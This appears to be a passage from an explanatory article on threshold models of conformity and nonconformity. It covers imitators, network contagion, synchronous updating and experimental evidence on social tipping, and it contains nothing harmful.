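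Here the imitators behave like conformists with a threshold of one third, but other payoffs can make them behave like nonconformists. They can also have several switching points, because the two highest payoffs can cross more than once. This can happen when the highest earner from each strategy changes with x.

Imitators can only copy people already using a strategy, so knowing x is not always enough to predict what they will do without also knowing who is using each strategy. If none of the people who prefer A were using it, the best-paid user of A would earn x instead of 4x, and the imitators wouldn't switch to A until x reached two thirds.

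### Populations with all three types

Fu and Ramazi (2020), in *Evolutionary Matrix-Game Dynamics Under Imitation in Heterogeneous Populations*, found that a population made up only of imitators always settles if everybody has the payoffs of a coordination game, or if everybody has those of a prisoner's dilemma. Lasting fluctuations require people with anticoordination payoffs.

*Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Conformists, Nonconformists, and Imitators* (Le, Aghaeeyan and Ramazi, 2024) studies populations that mix imitators with both kinds of best responder. People include themselves when counting how many play each strategy, and they revise one at a time. At an equilibrium, every conformist and nonconformist must be playing a best response to the current prevalence, as before. Also, if any imitators play A, no B-player may earn more than the highest-earning A-player, and the reverse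 holds if any imitators play B. Imitators can therefore be split between the strategies only if the two highest payoffs are equal.

An earlier version of the work, *Heterogeneous Mixed Populations of Coordinating, Anticoordinating, and Imitating Individuals*, gives an example with 75 people, 20 of them imitators, and equilibria at 24, 30, 36 and 46 cooperators. In the equilibrium with 30 cooperators, 15 imitators cooperate and five defect, and the best-paid cooperator and the best-paid defector both earn 45. If one more person cooperates, the best-paid cooperator's earnings rise to 48.7 and every imitator wants to cooperate. If one fewer person cooperates, those earnings fall to 41.3 and every imitator wants to defect. Equilibria at which imitators are divided are usually fragile in this way. The exceptions are those where the two top earnings stay equal when one person changes strategy.

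Some of these populations never settle. In an example with 68 people, there is no equilibrium, and the number of cooperators keeps moving between 26 and 30. If the only best responders are nonconformists and the imitators also have anticoordination payoffs, the population settles whenever it has an equilibrium.

### The flu-shot example

Aghaeeyan and Ramazi extend the model to large populations. In their flu-shot example, 69% of people are imitators, and everybody has one of four sets of payoffs:

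| Payoffs | Threshold | Imitators | Best responders |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0.605 | 25% | 11%, nonconformists |
| Second set | 0.318 | 13% | 5%, nonconformists |
| Third set | 0.286 | 14% | 3%, nonconformists |
| Fourth set | 0.281 | 17% | 12%, conformists |

A person with the third set of payoffs earns 1 − 0.8x with a booking and 0.2 + 2x without one. When x is near 0.286, these are the highest payoffs anyone gets from either choice. All the imitators therefore follow people with the third set of payoffs, so the imitators book when x is below 0.286 and cancel when it is above. An imitator with the first set of payoffs would earn more with a booking until x reached 0.605, but she cancels once x passes 0.286.

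Bookings therefore settle at about 28.6%. If the imitators responded to their own payoffs, bookings would settle at 60.5%, wherever they started. The people being copied make up only 17% of the population, and most of them are imitators themselves.

At 28.6%, the conformists and the first two groups of nonconformists all have bookings, and together they make up 28% of the population. The other 0.6% can be imitators, nonconformists with the third set of payoffs, or any mixture of the two, since all of these people are now indifferent. The prevalence of A is the same at all of these equilibria, which differ only in who plays it. Aghaeeyan and Ramazi call such a range of equilibria a continuum.

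This continuum is stable, even though divided imitators are usually fragile in the finite model. Below 28.6% all the imitators want to book, and above it they all want to cancel, so prevalence always returns to 28.6%. An extra booking makes booking less attractive to the imitators, whereas an extra cooperator in the 75-person example made cooperation more attractive to them.

A population as small as 100, though, can't make up the missing 0.6%, which is about half a person. If 28 people have bookings, the conformists among them want to cancel, and if 29 do, any imitators among them want to cancel instead.

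The imitators can also lose the person they were copying, because so few people with the third set of payoffs have bookings that the last of them may cancel. At 28 bookings, the highest earner with a booking then earns 0.7, while people with the third set of payoffs earn 0.76 without one. All 69 imitators then prefer not to book, until a nonconformist with the third set of payoffs books again and earns about 0.78.

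These fluctuations, around 28.6%, shrank in Aghaeeyan and Ramazi's simulations as the population grew from 100 to 400. Their proof that such fluctuations vanish in large populations is similar to the one for populations without imitators. The main extra difficulty is that imitators' choices depend on who is playing what. In the continuous model, when a group is abandoning a strategy, the share of its members still playing it shrinks but never reaches zero. There is therefore always somebody left to copy, and prevalence alone determines which strategy the imitators want. They needed a separate proof for starting points at which an entire group plays one strategy.

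### When imitators fail to settle

The proof assumes that no group's payoff line for A coincides with any group's payoff line for B. Suppose instead that one group always earns 3 from A, another always earns 3 from B, and nobody earns more while x is between 30% and 70%. The best-paid A-player and the best-paid B-player are then tied in that range, so imitators have no reason to prefer either strategy. The continuous model allows them to keep switching back and forth together, and Aghaeeyan and Ramazi point out that prevalence would then fluctuate indefinitely, even in an infinitely large population.

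For the swings to continue, most imitators would have to break ties in favour of A for a while and then in favour of B, and the payoffs give them no reason to do so. If ties always go to A, as in the finite model, the imitators all move to A for as long as the tie lasts. If each imitator tosses a coin, about half end up on each strategy, and in a large population the total number playing A hardly changes.

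## What changes when people see only their neighbours or revise at the same time?

Most people see only a small part of the population, such as their friends, colleagues and the people next door. A network model represents this by linking some pairs of people. A person's neighbours are the people she is linked to, and her threshold applies to the share of them who play A. Two people with the same threshold can then want different strategies at the same time because they have different neighbours.

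Ramazi and colleagues proved that when people revise one at a time, a network of only conformists or only nonconformists reaches an equilibrium with probability one. (Someone could in principle never get a turn, but the chance of that is zero.) This holds for any network shape and any mix of thresholds. The result is less obvious for nonconformists, because one who switches to differ from one neighbour may end up matching another.

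### Why one-type networks settle

The score used to explain why conformists stop switching in a well-mixed population needs only a small change when people see only their neighbours. For each person, let T be the smallest number of A-playing neighbours that will make them play A. The score is the number of links between two A-players, minus the sum of T − ½ over all A-players.

Subtracting the ½ from T means that every switch, even one at a tie, now raises the score by at least ½.

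If all thresholds are strictly between 0 and 1, the highest and lowest possible scores differ by at most twice the number of links. A network with 100 links therefore settles after at most 400 switches, whatever the order of turns. The same limit applies to nonconformists. For them, the score is the sum of T + ½ over all A-players, minus the number of links between A-players, where T is the largest number of A-playing neighbours a person tolerates.

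The argument fails when a conformist is linked to a nonconformist, as it did for Carla and Nora. Vanelli and colleagues proved that a well-mixed population with at least one person of each type has no potential function.

The argument also requires links to be mutual. Suppose Ann, Beth and Cleo are nonconformists, and Ann watches only Beth, Beth watches only Cleo, and Cleo watches only Ann. With three people and two strategies, at least one always matches the person she is watching, so they never settle. This could matter on social media, where people follow strangers who don't follow them back. One-way links cause less trouble for conformists. *Robust Coordination of Linear Threshold Dynamics on Directed Weighted Networks* (2021) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for conformists to end up on the same strategy from any starting point, even if outside influences favour different strategies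 for different people and change over time.

### Conformists who hold together

Nonconformists don't always stop a network from settling. Suppose Carla and Nora both have a threshold of 0.6, and Carla also has some conformist friends with the same threshold who know each other but not Nora. Whether the conformists can all keep playing the same strategy depends on how many of these friends Carla has:

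| Carla's conformist friends | Conformists among her neighbours | Can the conformists all stay on A? | Can they all stay on B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | No | No |
| One | 50% | No | Yes |
| Two | 67% | Yes | Yes |

Carla keeps playing A as long as at least 60% of her neighbours do. If she has two conformist friends on A, Nora can play B without causing anyone to switch. To stay on B, Carla needs more than 40% of her neighbours on B, and one friend is enough for that.

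A group is τ-cohesive if each member has at least a share τ of her neighbours inside the group. Arditti, Como and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibria and learning dynamics in mixed network coordination/anti-coordination games*, proved that if the conformists all have threshold τ and are τ-cohesive, the network has an equilibrium in which they all play A. If they are (1 − τ)-cohesive, it has one in which they all play B. (When ties go to A, the second condition has to hold strictly.) In either case, the conformists have no reason to switch whatever the nonconformists do, so we can treat their choices as fixed. Only the nonconformists might then switch, and we can use their own score to show that they settle.

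Cohesion guarantees that an equilibrium exists, but the population may be unable to reach it. Arditti and colleagues give an example with nine conformists and one nonconformist. It has equilibria in which all nine conformists agree, but if four of them start on A and another four on B, the population never settles.

The same thing can happen to Carla. Suppose her neighbours are Nora and one friend in each of two close-knit groups of four conformists, and everyone's threshold is still 0.6. If all eight group members play the same strategy, Carla joins them and everybody settles. If one group plays A and the other plays B, each group has enough internal links to keep its strategy. Carla's two friends then play different strategies, so Nora's choice decides the majority among Carla's neighbours. Carla keeps switching to match Nora, and Nora keeps switching to differ from Carla, so neither ever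 settles.

To exclude such cases, Arditti and colleagues add a condition called indecomposability. Whenever the conformists are split into an A camp and a B camp, at least one of them must want to change camps, even if all her nonconformist neighbours are playing her camp's strategy. If the conformists are cohesive and indecomposable, then from any starting point some order of turns leads to an equilibrium in which they all play the same strategy. If turns come in random order, the population will eventually follow such a path. A network that fails one or both conditions may still settle.

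### Spreading from a few people

Cohesion can also stop a strategy from spreading. The economist Stephen Morris introduced the concept in a 2000 paper on contagion. According to Adam and colleagues, Morris asked whether a finite group of initial adopters could spread a strategy to everyone else in an infinite network of conformists with the same threshold.

A group of B-players can keep playing B forever if more than a share 1 − τ of each member's neighbours are also in the group. So A spreads to everyone if and only if, for some finite set of initial adopters, the remaining players contain no such group.

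Take people whose threshold for using the better messaging app is 0.2. They all use the poor app until two neighbours adopt the good one:

| Network | Largest threshold at which A can spread | Does the good app spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A line, two neighbours each | 1/2 | Yes |
| A square grid, four neighbours each | 1/4 | Yes |
| A three-dimensional grid, six neighbours each | 1/6 | No |

In the square grid, anyone outside a rectangle drawn around all the adopters has at most one of their four neighbours inside it. That is 25%, enough to persuade someone with a threshold of 0.2. In the three-dimensional grid, anyone outside a box drawn around the adopters has at most one of their six neighbours inside, or 17%, which is below the threshold. The app can therefore never spread beyond the box, so even a million initial adopters could not spread it to everybody.

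A cannot spread in this way on any network if the threshold is above one half. Someone who switches only when more than half of her neighbours play A removes more links between A-players and B-players than she creates. A finite group of adopters starts with a finite number of these links, so the spread must stop. Only a risk-dominant strategy, or one that ties with its rival at a threshold of one half, can spread by contagion from a small group to the whole population. This is why hare hunting could spread from two neighbours around the circle of stag hunters, but stag hunting could not.

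### Path length

Networks usually have far more equilibria than well-mixed populations. Xia and colleagues give an example with 50 people in a line, all with a threshold of 0.37. If they are all conformists, the only equilibria are all A and all B, but if they are all nonconformists, there are 1,221,537 equilibria. A nonconformist in the line plays A if no neighbour does and B otherwise, so any pattern is an equilibrium if no two A-players are adjacent and every B-player is next to at least one A-player.

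Xia and colleagues then generated networks of 30 people with four neighbours each on average and checked every possible state, about a billion per network, for equilibria. Each population was either all conformists or all nonconformists, with a single threshold. Networks with more closed triangles, in which a person's friends know each other, had fewer equilibria for conformists and more for nonconformists. Networks dominated by a few well-connected people had fewer equilibria for both types, because those people's choices largely determined everyone else's.

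They found that one measure accounted for most of these patterns. They call it the average path length and describe it as the number of links between a person and whoever is furthest from her, averaged over the network. They also simulated 20 real networks of 16 to 39 members, including friendships, workplaces and herds of animals:

| | Conformists | Nonconformists |
|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria, as paths get longer | Rises, then falls | Rises |
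| Time to settle, as paths get longer | Rises | Falls |
| Correlation between path length and time to settle in the real networks | 0.87 | −0.48 |

The line again shows why the two types differ. Among conformists, the winning strategy has to spread from neighbour to neighbour until it reaches the far end. Nonconformists can settle locally. For example, if five in a row all play A, the second and fourth can switch to B, and then nobody in the row needs to switch again.

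The evidence linking path length to settling time is fairly weak for nonconformists. A correlation of −0.48 means that path length accounts for less than a quarter of the variation in settling time among the 20 networks. The average number of neighbours per member also ranged from 3.6 to 22, and denser networks tend to have shorter paths, so the comparison can't separate the effect of path length from that of density. The links came from real networks, but the behaviour was simulated.

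To test how robust equilibria are, Xia and colleagues also added one random link to a population in equilibrium and counted how many people had changed strategy once it settled again. Conformists usually changed less, because they had often all settled on the same strategy, and a link between two people who already agree gives neither a reason to switch.

No one is likely to find a quick way to count the equilibria of large networks. Adam and colleagues proved that the problem is #P-complete for conformists, which puts it among the hardest counting problems of its kind. Even on a simple ring, the number of equilibria can be as low as two or grow exponentially with the number of people, depending on their thresholds.

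### When everybody revises at once

If two nonconformists both play A and reconsider at the same moment, both switch to B. In the next round they both switch back, and so on forever.

Adam and colleagues proved that when everyone in a network of conformists revises at the same time, the network eventually either stops changing or alternates between two states. The time this takes grows no faster than the square of the number of people. They also proved that networks in which some or all links make people want to differ end in one of these two ways, as long as the two people on each link either both want to match or both want to differ. This includes networks made up only of nonconformists.

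Part of the proof turns simultaneous moves into turns. It makes two copies of every person, one for odd rounds and one for even rounds, and links each person's odd copy to the even copies of their neighbours. In every round, one set of copies responds to the other. Copies in the same set have no links, so it makes no difference whether they move together or one by one. The doubled network is therefore an ordinary one-type network with people taking turns, and it settles. From then on, each person makes the same choice in every odd round and the same, possibly different, choice in every even round.

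In the flu-shot town with three kinds of free rider, bookings settled at 50% when residents took turns. If they all reconsider at once, bookings that start at 60% fall to 30%, rise to 70%, then fall to 30% again. Bookings that start at zero alternate between 100% and zero.

Perfect synchrony is rare, and Ramazi and colleagues proved that one-type networks still almost surely settle when revision is only partly synchronous. For example, if each of the two nonconformists reconsiders with some fixed chance in each round, they settle the first time exactly one of them does:

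| Chance of reconsidering in a round | Average wait before they settle |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 rounds |
| 90% | 5.6 rounds |
| 99% | 51 rounds |
| 100% | Forever |

A large group that will almost surely reach equilibrium may still take too long for that to matter in practice. Suppose 1,000 nonconformists all see each other and have a threshold of one half, and each has a 50% chance of reconsidering in every round. They are in equilibrium only when exactly 500 play A. But the share playing A jumps back and forth between about one third and two thirds, passing over one half. The group would eventually hit 500 by chance, but only after an astronomically long time.

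### Synchronous mixed populations

When a population has both conformists and nonconformists, cycles can last longer than two rounds. If Carla and Nora reconsider at the same time, they go through all four combinations of in and out before repeating.

*Anti-conformism in the threshold model of collective behavior* (Grabisch and Li, 2019) studies populations in which conformists and nonconformists all revise at the same time. It looks for the states and cycles such a population can end up in, and for cascades that spread an opinion through it. In the well-mixed case, prevalence goes from x to F(x) in each round, as in Granovetter's crowds. Revising together can produce different results from taking turns. If 80% of the population are nonconformists, 20% are conformists and everybody has a threshold of 0.6, prevalence settles at 60% when people take turns but alternates between 80% and 20%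 when everyone revises together.

Simultaneous revision can also remove an equilibrium. The 60/30/10 population settled at either 70% or 85% when people took turns. When everybody revises together, all the nonconformists respond to a small deviation from 85%, instead of just enough of them to correct it. From 84%, prevalence goes to 100%, then to 40%, and then to 70%, where it stays. The equilibrium at 70% survives because no group is split between the two strategies there.

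*The threshold model with anticonformity under random sequential updating* (Nowak, Grabisch and Sznajd-Weron, 2022) applies Grabisch and Li's rule to people who revise one at a time and have no fixed type. At each revision, a person opposes the crowd with probability p and otherwise follows it. In a large well-mixed population, this gives the same F as a fixed share p of nonconformists with the same thresholds, so prevalence moves in the same way. Unlike in the model with fixed types, individuals never stop switching.

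When thresholds are bunched around a middle value, as psychologists find for many traits, Nowak and colleagues often find a critical mass. If people seldom oppose the crowd, an innovation that starts above the critical mass reaches a high level of adoption, and one that starts below it stays rare. If people oppose the crowd often enough, only one of these outcomes remains.

*A model of anonymous influence with anti-conformist agents* (2019) describes a related model in which people respond to others' opinions with some randomness. Even with this randomness, mixing conformists and nonconformists can produce polarisation, cycles and nearly chaotic behaviour. Under other conditions, the society behaves almost as if it had no nonconformists.

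### People with two thresholds

People like the stranger who avoids both empty and packed restaurants have a lower and an upper threshold. In *Threshold models of interpersonal effects in consumer demand*, Granovetter and Soong (1986) analysed buyers who respond to how many others have bought, including some with both thresholds. They found that a market with such buyers can have stable prices and quantities, but doesn't settle for many plausible parameter values.

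Suppose everybody in a town wants to eat at the restaurant if last night's turnout was between her two thresholds. Lower thresholds are spread evenly from 0% to 50% of the town, and upper thresholds from 50% to 100%. If turnout was x, the share of people who want to go tonight is 2x when x is below one half and 2(1 − x) when it is above. Here are two runs that start almost identically:

| Night | Start at 20% | Start at 20.1% |
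|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 40% | 43.2% |
| 7 | 40% | 27.2% |
| 9 | 40% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 80% | 17.6% |

The first run alternates between 40% and 80%, but any small error pushes it out of this cycle. The difference between the runs doubles every night until they are unrelated, which mathematicians call chaotic behaviour. Nobody in the town acts at random, but someone who knew everybody's thresholds exactly and the turnout to within a tenth of a percentage point couldn't predict the size of the crowd ten nights ahead.

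The instability comes from too many people reconsidering at once. There is an equilibrium at a turnout of two thirds, where exactly two thirds of the town wants to go. If people decided one at a time and could see the current turnout, turnout would settle there. It would also settle there if fewer than two thirds of the town reconsidered on any given night and the rest repeated what they did the night before.

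A population in which each person has one threshold can behave just as irregularly if it mixes conformists and nonconformists. Suppose 40% of people are conformists with thresholds spread evenly between 40% and 70%, and 60% are nonconformists with thresholds spread evenly between 70% and 100%. If nobody plays A at first and everyone revises at the same time, the share playing A over the next eight rounds is 60%, 87%, 67%, 96%, 49%, 72%, 96% and 47%, with no sign of settling.

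### Old information

When everyone revises at the same time, they all respond to the previous round, so synchronous revision is a kind of delay. The free riders who saw week-old booking figures kept overshooting because of delay too, even though they took turns.

The mathematician Jonathan Touboul built a well-known model of this problem and called it the hipster effect. Hipsters want to look different from most people but take time to notice what most people are wearing. If they notice quickly, they stay divided between two styles. If the delay passes a critical length, they start to switch together. At any moment most of them look alike, and by the time they notice, they all change to the other style.

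How much delay a population can tolerate depends on how varied its members are. Suppose a large town of free riders all get a reminder every two weeks on average, and their thresholds are spread evenly around 50%. The table gives the point up to which small disturbances die away. The middle column is for people who take turns but see old figures, and the last column is for people who revise in rounds using the latest figures:

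| Thresholds | Age of the figures | Share revising in each round |
|---|---|---|
| All at 50% | Any delay causes swings | Any share causes swings |
| Between 40% and 60% | Up to 5 days | Up to 33% |
| Between 25% and 75% | Up to 17 days | Up to 67% |
| Between 0% and 100% | Any delay is safe | Any share below 100% |

When thresholds are close together, a small change in bookings changes many people's minds, so an outdated figure misleads much of the town. It misleads only a few people when thresholds vary widely. Randomness in the choices of Touboul's hipsters has a similar steadying effect.

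Conformists can also stabilise bookings. If thresholds are between 25% and 75%, replacing a quarter of the free riders with conformists whose thresholds have the same spread keeps bookings stable however long the delay. When an old figure wrongly makes bookings look rare, free riders book and conformists cancel, so their errors partly offset each other.

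## Do real people behave as if they had thresholds?

In laboratory games with clear payoffs, people choose the strategy implied by their threshold more than nine times in ten. Outside the laboratory, there is good evidence that people respond to how common a choice is, but very little evidence of where any individual's threshold lies.

### Games with known thresholds

Lim and Neary (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics*, had 240 students in Hong Kong play Neary's Language Game in groups of 20 for 200 rounds. Each group contained fans of strategy A and fans of strategy B. After every round, players saw how many people had chosen each strategy. The experimenters set the payoffs, so they knew everybody's threshold. In the first of three versions of the game, A paid more than B for fans of A if at least 9 of the 19 other players chose A, and for fans of B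 if at least 13 did.

More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round, but the rest don't look like random mistakes. Players who had just chosen a best response deviated in the next round only 3% to 4% of the time, while those who had just deviated did so again about half the time. Players also resisted giving up their favourite. When A was the best response in the first version, fans of B deviated in 21% of their choices and fans of A in 2%. Some players said afterwards that they had wanted to signal their unhappiness with how things were going.

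An observer who didn't know the payoffs would have overestimated the thresholds of B's fans, because some of them kept playing B after A's payoff had become higher. The pattern also supports Bergin and Lipman's warning that error rates may differ between equilibria.

It is less clear whether people avoid costly errors in particular. In *A behavioral study of "noise" in coordination games* (2015), Mäs and Nax found that 96% of choices in a network experiment were best responses, and that people deviated less often when it would cost them more. In *Random Deviations Improve Micro–Macro Predictions* (2020), Mäs and Helbing report two closely related experiments with 260 people in Zurich, where 96% of choices were again best responses. Each player earned one unit of money for every neighbour who matched her colour, plus a bonus for choosing the colour assigned to her. In the curve they fitted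 to the data, the probability that a player chose the worse colour was 18% when it cost her one unit, 1% when it cost three, and less than 0.1% when it cost five.

Lim and Neary found instead that the chance of a deviation in their game depended on the payoff from the best response but not on the payoff from the deviation. They point out that half of the treatments in the Mäs and Nax experiment had only six payoff levels, compared with 80 in theirs. However, the effects of the two payoffs are hard to separate in their game too. Every extra A-player raises the payoff from A and lowers the payoff from B, so for a given player with a given best response, one payoff determines the other. Separating the effects requires comparing different players, games or best responses.

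These experiments also made it unusually easy to choose a best response. Mäs and Helbing withheld the information that players would have needed to imitate high earners or plan ahead. Lim and Neary showed people only the previous round and, after the tenth round, gave them ten seconds to choose. Once a group has settled on one strategy, anyone who repeats her last choice counts as choosing a best response. In *Coordination on Networks* (Antonioni, Cacault and colleagues, 2013), subjects did not simply respond to the previous round, and simulations matched the laboratory results only when they used the rule subjects had actually followed. The figures of 92% and 96% show that people can act on a threshold in a simple setting, but they may do so less reliably elsewhere.

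Some of the remaining inconsistency may arise because people find it hard to judge what a choice is worth. *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* attributes roughly half of the noise in its subjects' choices to small errors in judging this.

### Following the majority to learn

In those games, other people's choices affected what each player earned. People may also follow a majority because they think it is better informed. Efferson, Lalive and colleagues (2007) studied this second motive in *Conformists and Mavericks*. They had 70 students in Zurich choose repeatedly between two technologies, red and blue. Payoffs were random, but one colour paid 38 on average and the other 30. Thirty students saw what they earned after each choice and could learn from it. The other 40, called social learners, saw only how many in a group of five of those 30 had just chosen each colour.

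When asked afterwards how they had used this information, 28 social learners said they had tended to follow the majority, 11 said neither the majority nor the minority, and one said the minority. The 28 did respond to the majority, but the other 12 showed almost no response on average. In the terms used here, those 12 resemble stubborn players more than nonconformists.

Efferson and colleagues count people as conformists only if they exaggerate the majority. Someone who chooses red 60% of the time when 60% of others do is just copying in proportion, which leaves the majority the same size. Here is the response they estimated for the 28 stated conformists, alongside two simpler rules:

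| Students choosing red, out of five | Proportional copying | Stated conformists (fitted) | Threshold of one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 12% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 25% | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 80% | 88% | 100% |

The response jumps at one half, as the threshold rule predicts, but is far from all-or-nothing. This may reflect people's memory of earlier rounds rather than carelessness. Someone who has seen four or five students choose red in each of the last six rounds has good reason to stay with red if only two choose it in the seventh. A threshold rule that depends only on the current x leaves out such memory.

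Older studies can't show whether people copy a majority more than in proportion to its size. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people heard a unanimous group give an obviously wrong answer about the length of a line, and some agreed with it. Larger majorities persuaded more people, but that would also happen if people copied less than proportionally. The subjects could also see the right answer for themselves, so their responses depended on both what they saw and what the group said.

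In the Zurich experiment, the students who could see their earnings gradually learned which colour was better, so following the majority paid well. Since nobody had a reason to avoid the majority, the near absence of minority followers does not show that nonconformists are rare in situations where crowding or free riding matters.

Experiments with other games have also found a mixture of types. Dong, Li and colleagues, in *Evolution of Conformity in Social Dilemmas*, cite experiments in which people repeatedly contributed money to a shared pot. About half moved their contributions towards the group's average. In one experiment, this share stayed near 50% in all nine treatments, which had different incentives. These people adjusted an amount rather than switching between two strategies, so their behaviour is evidence of conformity but not of a threshold.

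### Do groups tip where the payoffs predict?

A threshold rule can predict individuals' choices well and still get the group's outcome wrong. Mäs and Helbing placed 20 people on a circle, each with four neighbours, and gave each person a bonus for choosing one colour, alternating between red and blue around the circle. With a bonus of one unit, a player should choose her bonus colour as long as at least two neighbours choose that colour too. If everybody starts with their bonus colour, each player has exactly two matching neighbours, so nobody should ever switch.

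In all three groups with this bonus, everybody soon chose the same colour. Two well-placed deviations are enough to start a cascade around the circle. When the bonus was three units, one matching neighbour was enough to keep a player on her own colour, and the mixed pattern lasted for all 150 rounds in all three groups. A model with the same thresholds plus occasional errors predicted both results.

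Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested whether a committed minority could overturn a convention. They divided 194 people recruited online into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, people met in random pairs and each typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used the same alternative name.

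In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25%, the other players mostly kept the old name, and on average only 6% of them were using the new one at the end. In the five where confederates made up 25% to 31%, most of the group adopted the new name. One of these groups had just one more confederate than a group where the new name didn't catch on. The largest share of confederates that failed to change the name was 21%.

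Both names paid the same, so each player's threshold was one half. A quarter of the group could be enough because players didn't know x and could judge only from their own recent encounters. In Centola and colleagues' model, people choose the name that has been most common among their last few partners. Some people happen to meet several users of the new name in a row and adopt it, so others then encounter it more often.

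If people remember three partners, the share who prefer the new name is 3x² − 2x³. This is the curve for which a committed minority of one ninth was enough in an earlier section. Longer memories average out the luck, so the minority has to be larger:

| Partners remembered | Committed minority needed in a large population |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 12 | 24% |
| 100 | 39% |

Centola and colleagues found that a memory of 9 to 13 partners fitted their subjects best, correctly predicting 80% of choices. With memories of that length, the minority needed to tip a group is about 22% to 26%, close to the size at which the groups did tip. The agreement is encouraging, but they estimated memory from the same players whose tipping they wanted to explain. They also warn that the critical size is not universally 25%.

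In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) used payoffs to predict the behaviour of 1,020 people in 54 societies, most with 20 members. People met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, but in every round each person had some chance of coming to prefer green, until everyone did. When the two people in a pair chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first people to leave blue paid the most.

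If b is the gain from choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, someone who prefers green should choose it once the share choosing green reaches

τ = 1/2 − b/(2p).

This threshold is above zero whenever p is greater than b. By this formula alone, nobody would ever be the first to choose green, and the society would stay on blue. Andreoni and colleagues therefore let people look ahead. A person who thinks that her switch will bring the change forward by γ rounds has a threshold of 1/2 − (1 + γ)b/(2p), which can be negative. They assumed that γ follows a normal distribution across people. If its average and standard deviation are both 1, F(x) gives these results for a large society:

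| Threshold from payoffs alone | People willing to switch first | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 56% | Everyone switches |
| 30% | 31% | Everyone switches |
| 35% | 9% | Everyone switches |
| 38% | 1.5% | Switching stops at about 2.5% |
| 43% | Almost nobody | Blue survives |

For the experiment, the model predicted that societies would abandon blue if the threshold from payoffs alone was below 35%, and that their chances of abandoning it would fall quickly to zero above that. These predictions were correct for 96% of the societies.

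This is the best evidence that threshold models can predict tipping, but it doesn't confirm 35% as the dividing line. In the conditions that compared different payoffs, the experimenters set the threshold at 23%, 30% or 43%, so any line between 30% and 43% would have fitted those results about as well. The prediction also needed an assumption, beyond the payoffs, about how much people believed they could speed up the change. The people who switched first tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

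In another condition, participants chose the penalties themselves. They set the penalties too high, and their societies kept a colour that had become worse for them.

### One adoption curve, three explanations

In the field, nobody sets the payoffs, and often the only data are how many people have adopted something by each date. Suppose 10% of a town has adopted a new product after one week, 30% after two, 60% after three and 90% after four. At least three explanations fit equally well:

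- The thresholds are spread out. A tenth of the town adopts whatever others do, another 20% wait for 10% to have adopted, another 30% wait for 30%, and another 30% wait for 60%.
- People are learning about quality. A laboratory publishes a favourable test each week from the second week on. The same four groups want to see none, one, two or three tests first.
- The price falls every week, and the same four groups buy when it reaches what they are willing to pay.

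To see the difference, suppose a sponsor pays the second group to adopt a week early:

| Week | Without the sponsor | Spread-out thresholds | Weekly tests | Falling price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 30% | 60% | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 60% | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Paying one group to adopt makes the others adopt sooner only if people have thresholds. Withholding a test or freezing the price would then distinguish between the other two explanations. Thresholds are harder to tell from learning when people learn about quality from early adopters, because more early adopters then provide more evidence, so adoption speeds up under either explanation. To separate them, an experimenter has to change the prevalence people see without changing what they know about quality.

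Surveys that ask people about their contacts have the same problem. According to KFF's *Seeing Others Vaccinated May Be The Best Cure For Vaccine Hesitancy*, 52% of Americans who knew somebody vaccinated against COVID-19 in January 2021 wanted the vaccine as soon as possible, compared with 37% of those who didn't. Their friends' example may have persuaded them, but the two groups probably also differed in other ways that affected their interest in the vaccine. White adults were more likely than Black or Latino adults to have been vaccinated or to know someone who had, and the likelihood also varied with income.

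Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, in *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, make the same point about the data that researchers traditionally used to study tipping. The data show that sudden changes happen, but researchers can't use them to identify a model that would predict those changes.

### What vaccination data can show

Aghaeeyan, Ramazi and Lewis (2023), in *Revealing the unseen*, concluded from US vaccination data that about half of Americans had probably relied on other people's experience when deciding whether to get the COVID-19 vaccine. If so, a fast early rollout would also have helped by giving hesitant people more experience to go on.

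Relying on other people's experience is closer to learning about quality than to having a threshold. A person might get vaccinated after ten friends have had no serious side effects, whether those ten are 5% or 50% of the people she knows. The estimate therefore doesn't show how many Americans were conformists in the sense used here. It can't show how many were nonconformists either, because nobody can undo a vaccination and the data don't identify people who would have reversed theirs once coverage was high.

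*Identifiability analysis of vaccination decision-making dynamics* (2024) examines what can be inferred from a curve of cumulative vaccinations about a population of refusers, imitators, and rationalists, the last of whom decide by their own payoffs. Besides the curve, the analysis uses labelled groups, such as seniors and everyone else, and what is known about each group to rank the groups' payoffs at different times. It also allows for a vaccine shortage in the first months. Payoffs can change when, for example, a government announces vaccine certificates or news of a severe side effect spreads. From the curve alone, a jump in vaccinations after such an announcement could look like a population passing its tipping point.

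### Measuring thresholds directly

The most direct method is to ask each person what she would choose if 10% of others had chosen A, if 20% had, and so on. Her threshold is the point where her answer changes, and the direction of the change shows whether she is a conformist or a nonconformist. Someone whose answer changes twice would have two thresholds, like the stranger choosing a restaurant. Hypothetical answers have no consequences for the person giving them, but in a laboratory the experimenter can fix this by carrying out the answer each person gave for the share of others who actually chose A.

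Researchers can also randomise the prevalence that people see, as Galizzi did with messages about flu-shot coverage. Each person sees one figure and makes one choice, which is more natural and doesn't push anyone to give consistent answers. But this estimates only F(x), the share who prefer A when shown prevalence x, and very different populations can have the same F.

Suppose half the people in one town always choose A and the other half always choose B. In another town, half are conformists and half are nonconformists, all with a threshold of 0.4. Whether people are told that 25%, 50% or 75% of others choose A, half of each town chooses A. Judging by the averages, prevalence seems to affect nobody in either town, although it affects everybody in the second. Asking each person what they would choose at each prevalence would reveal the difference.

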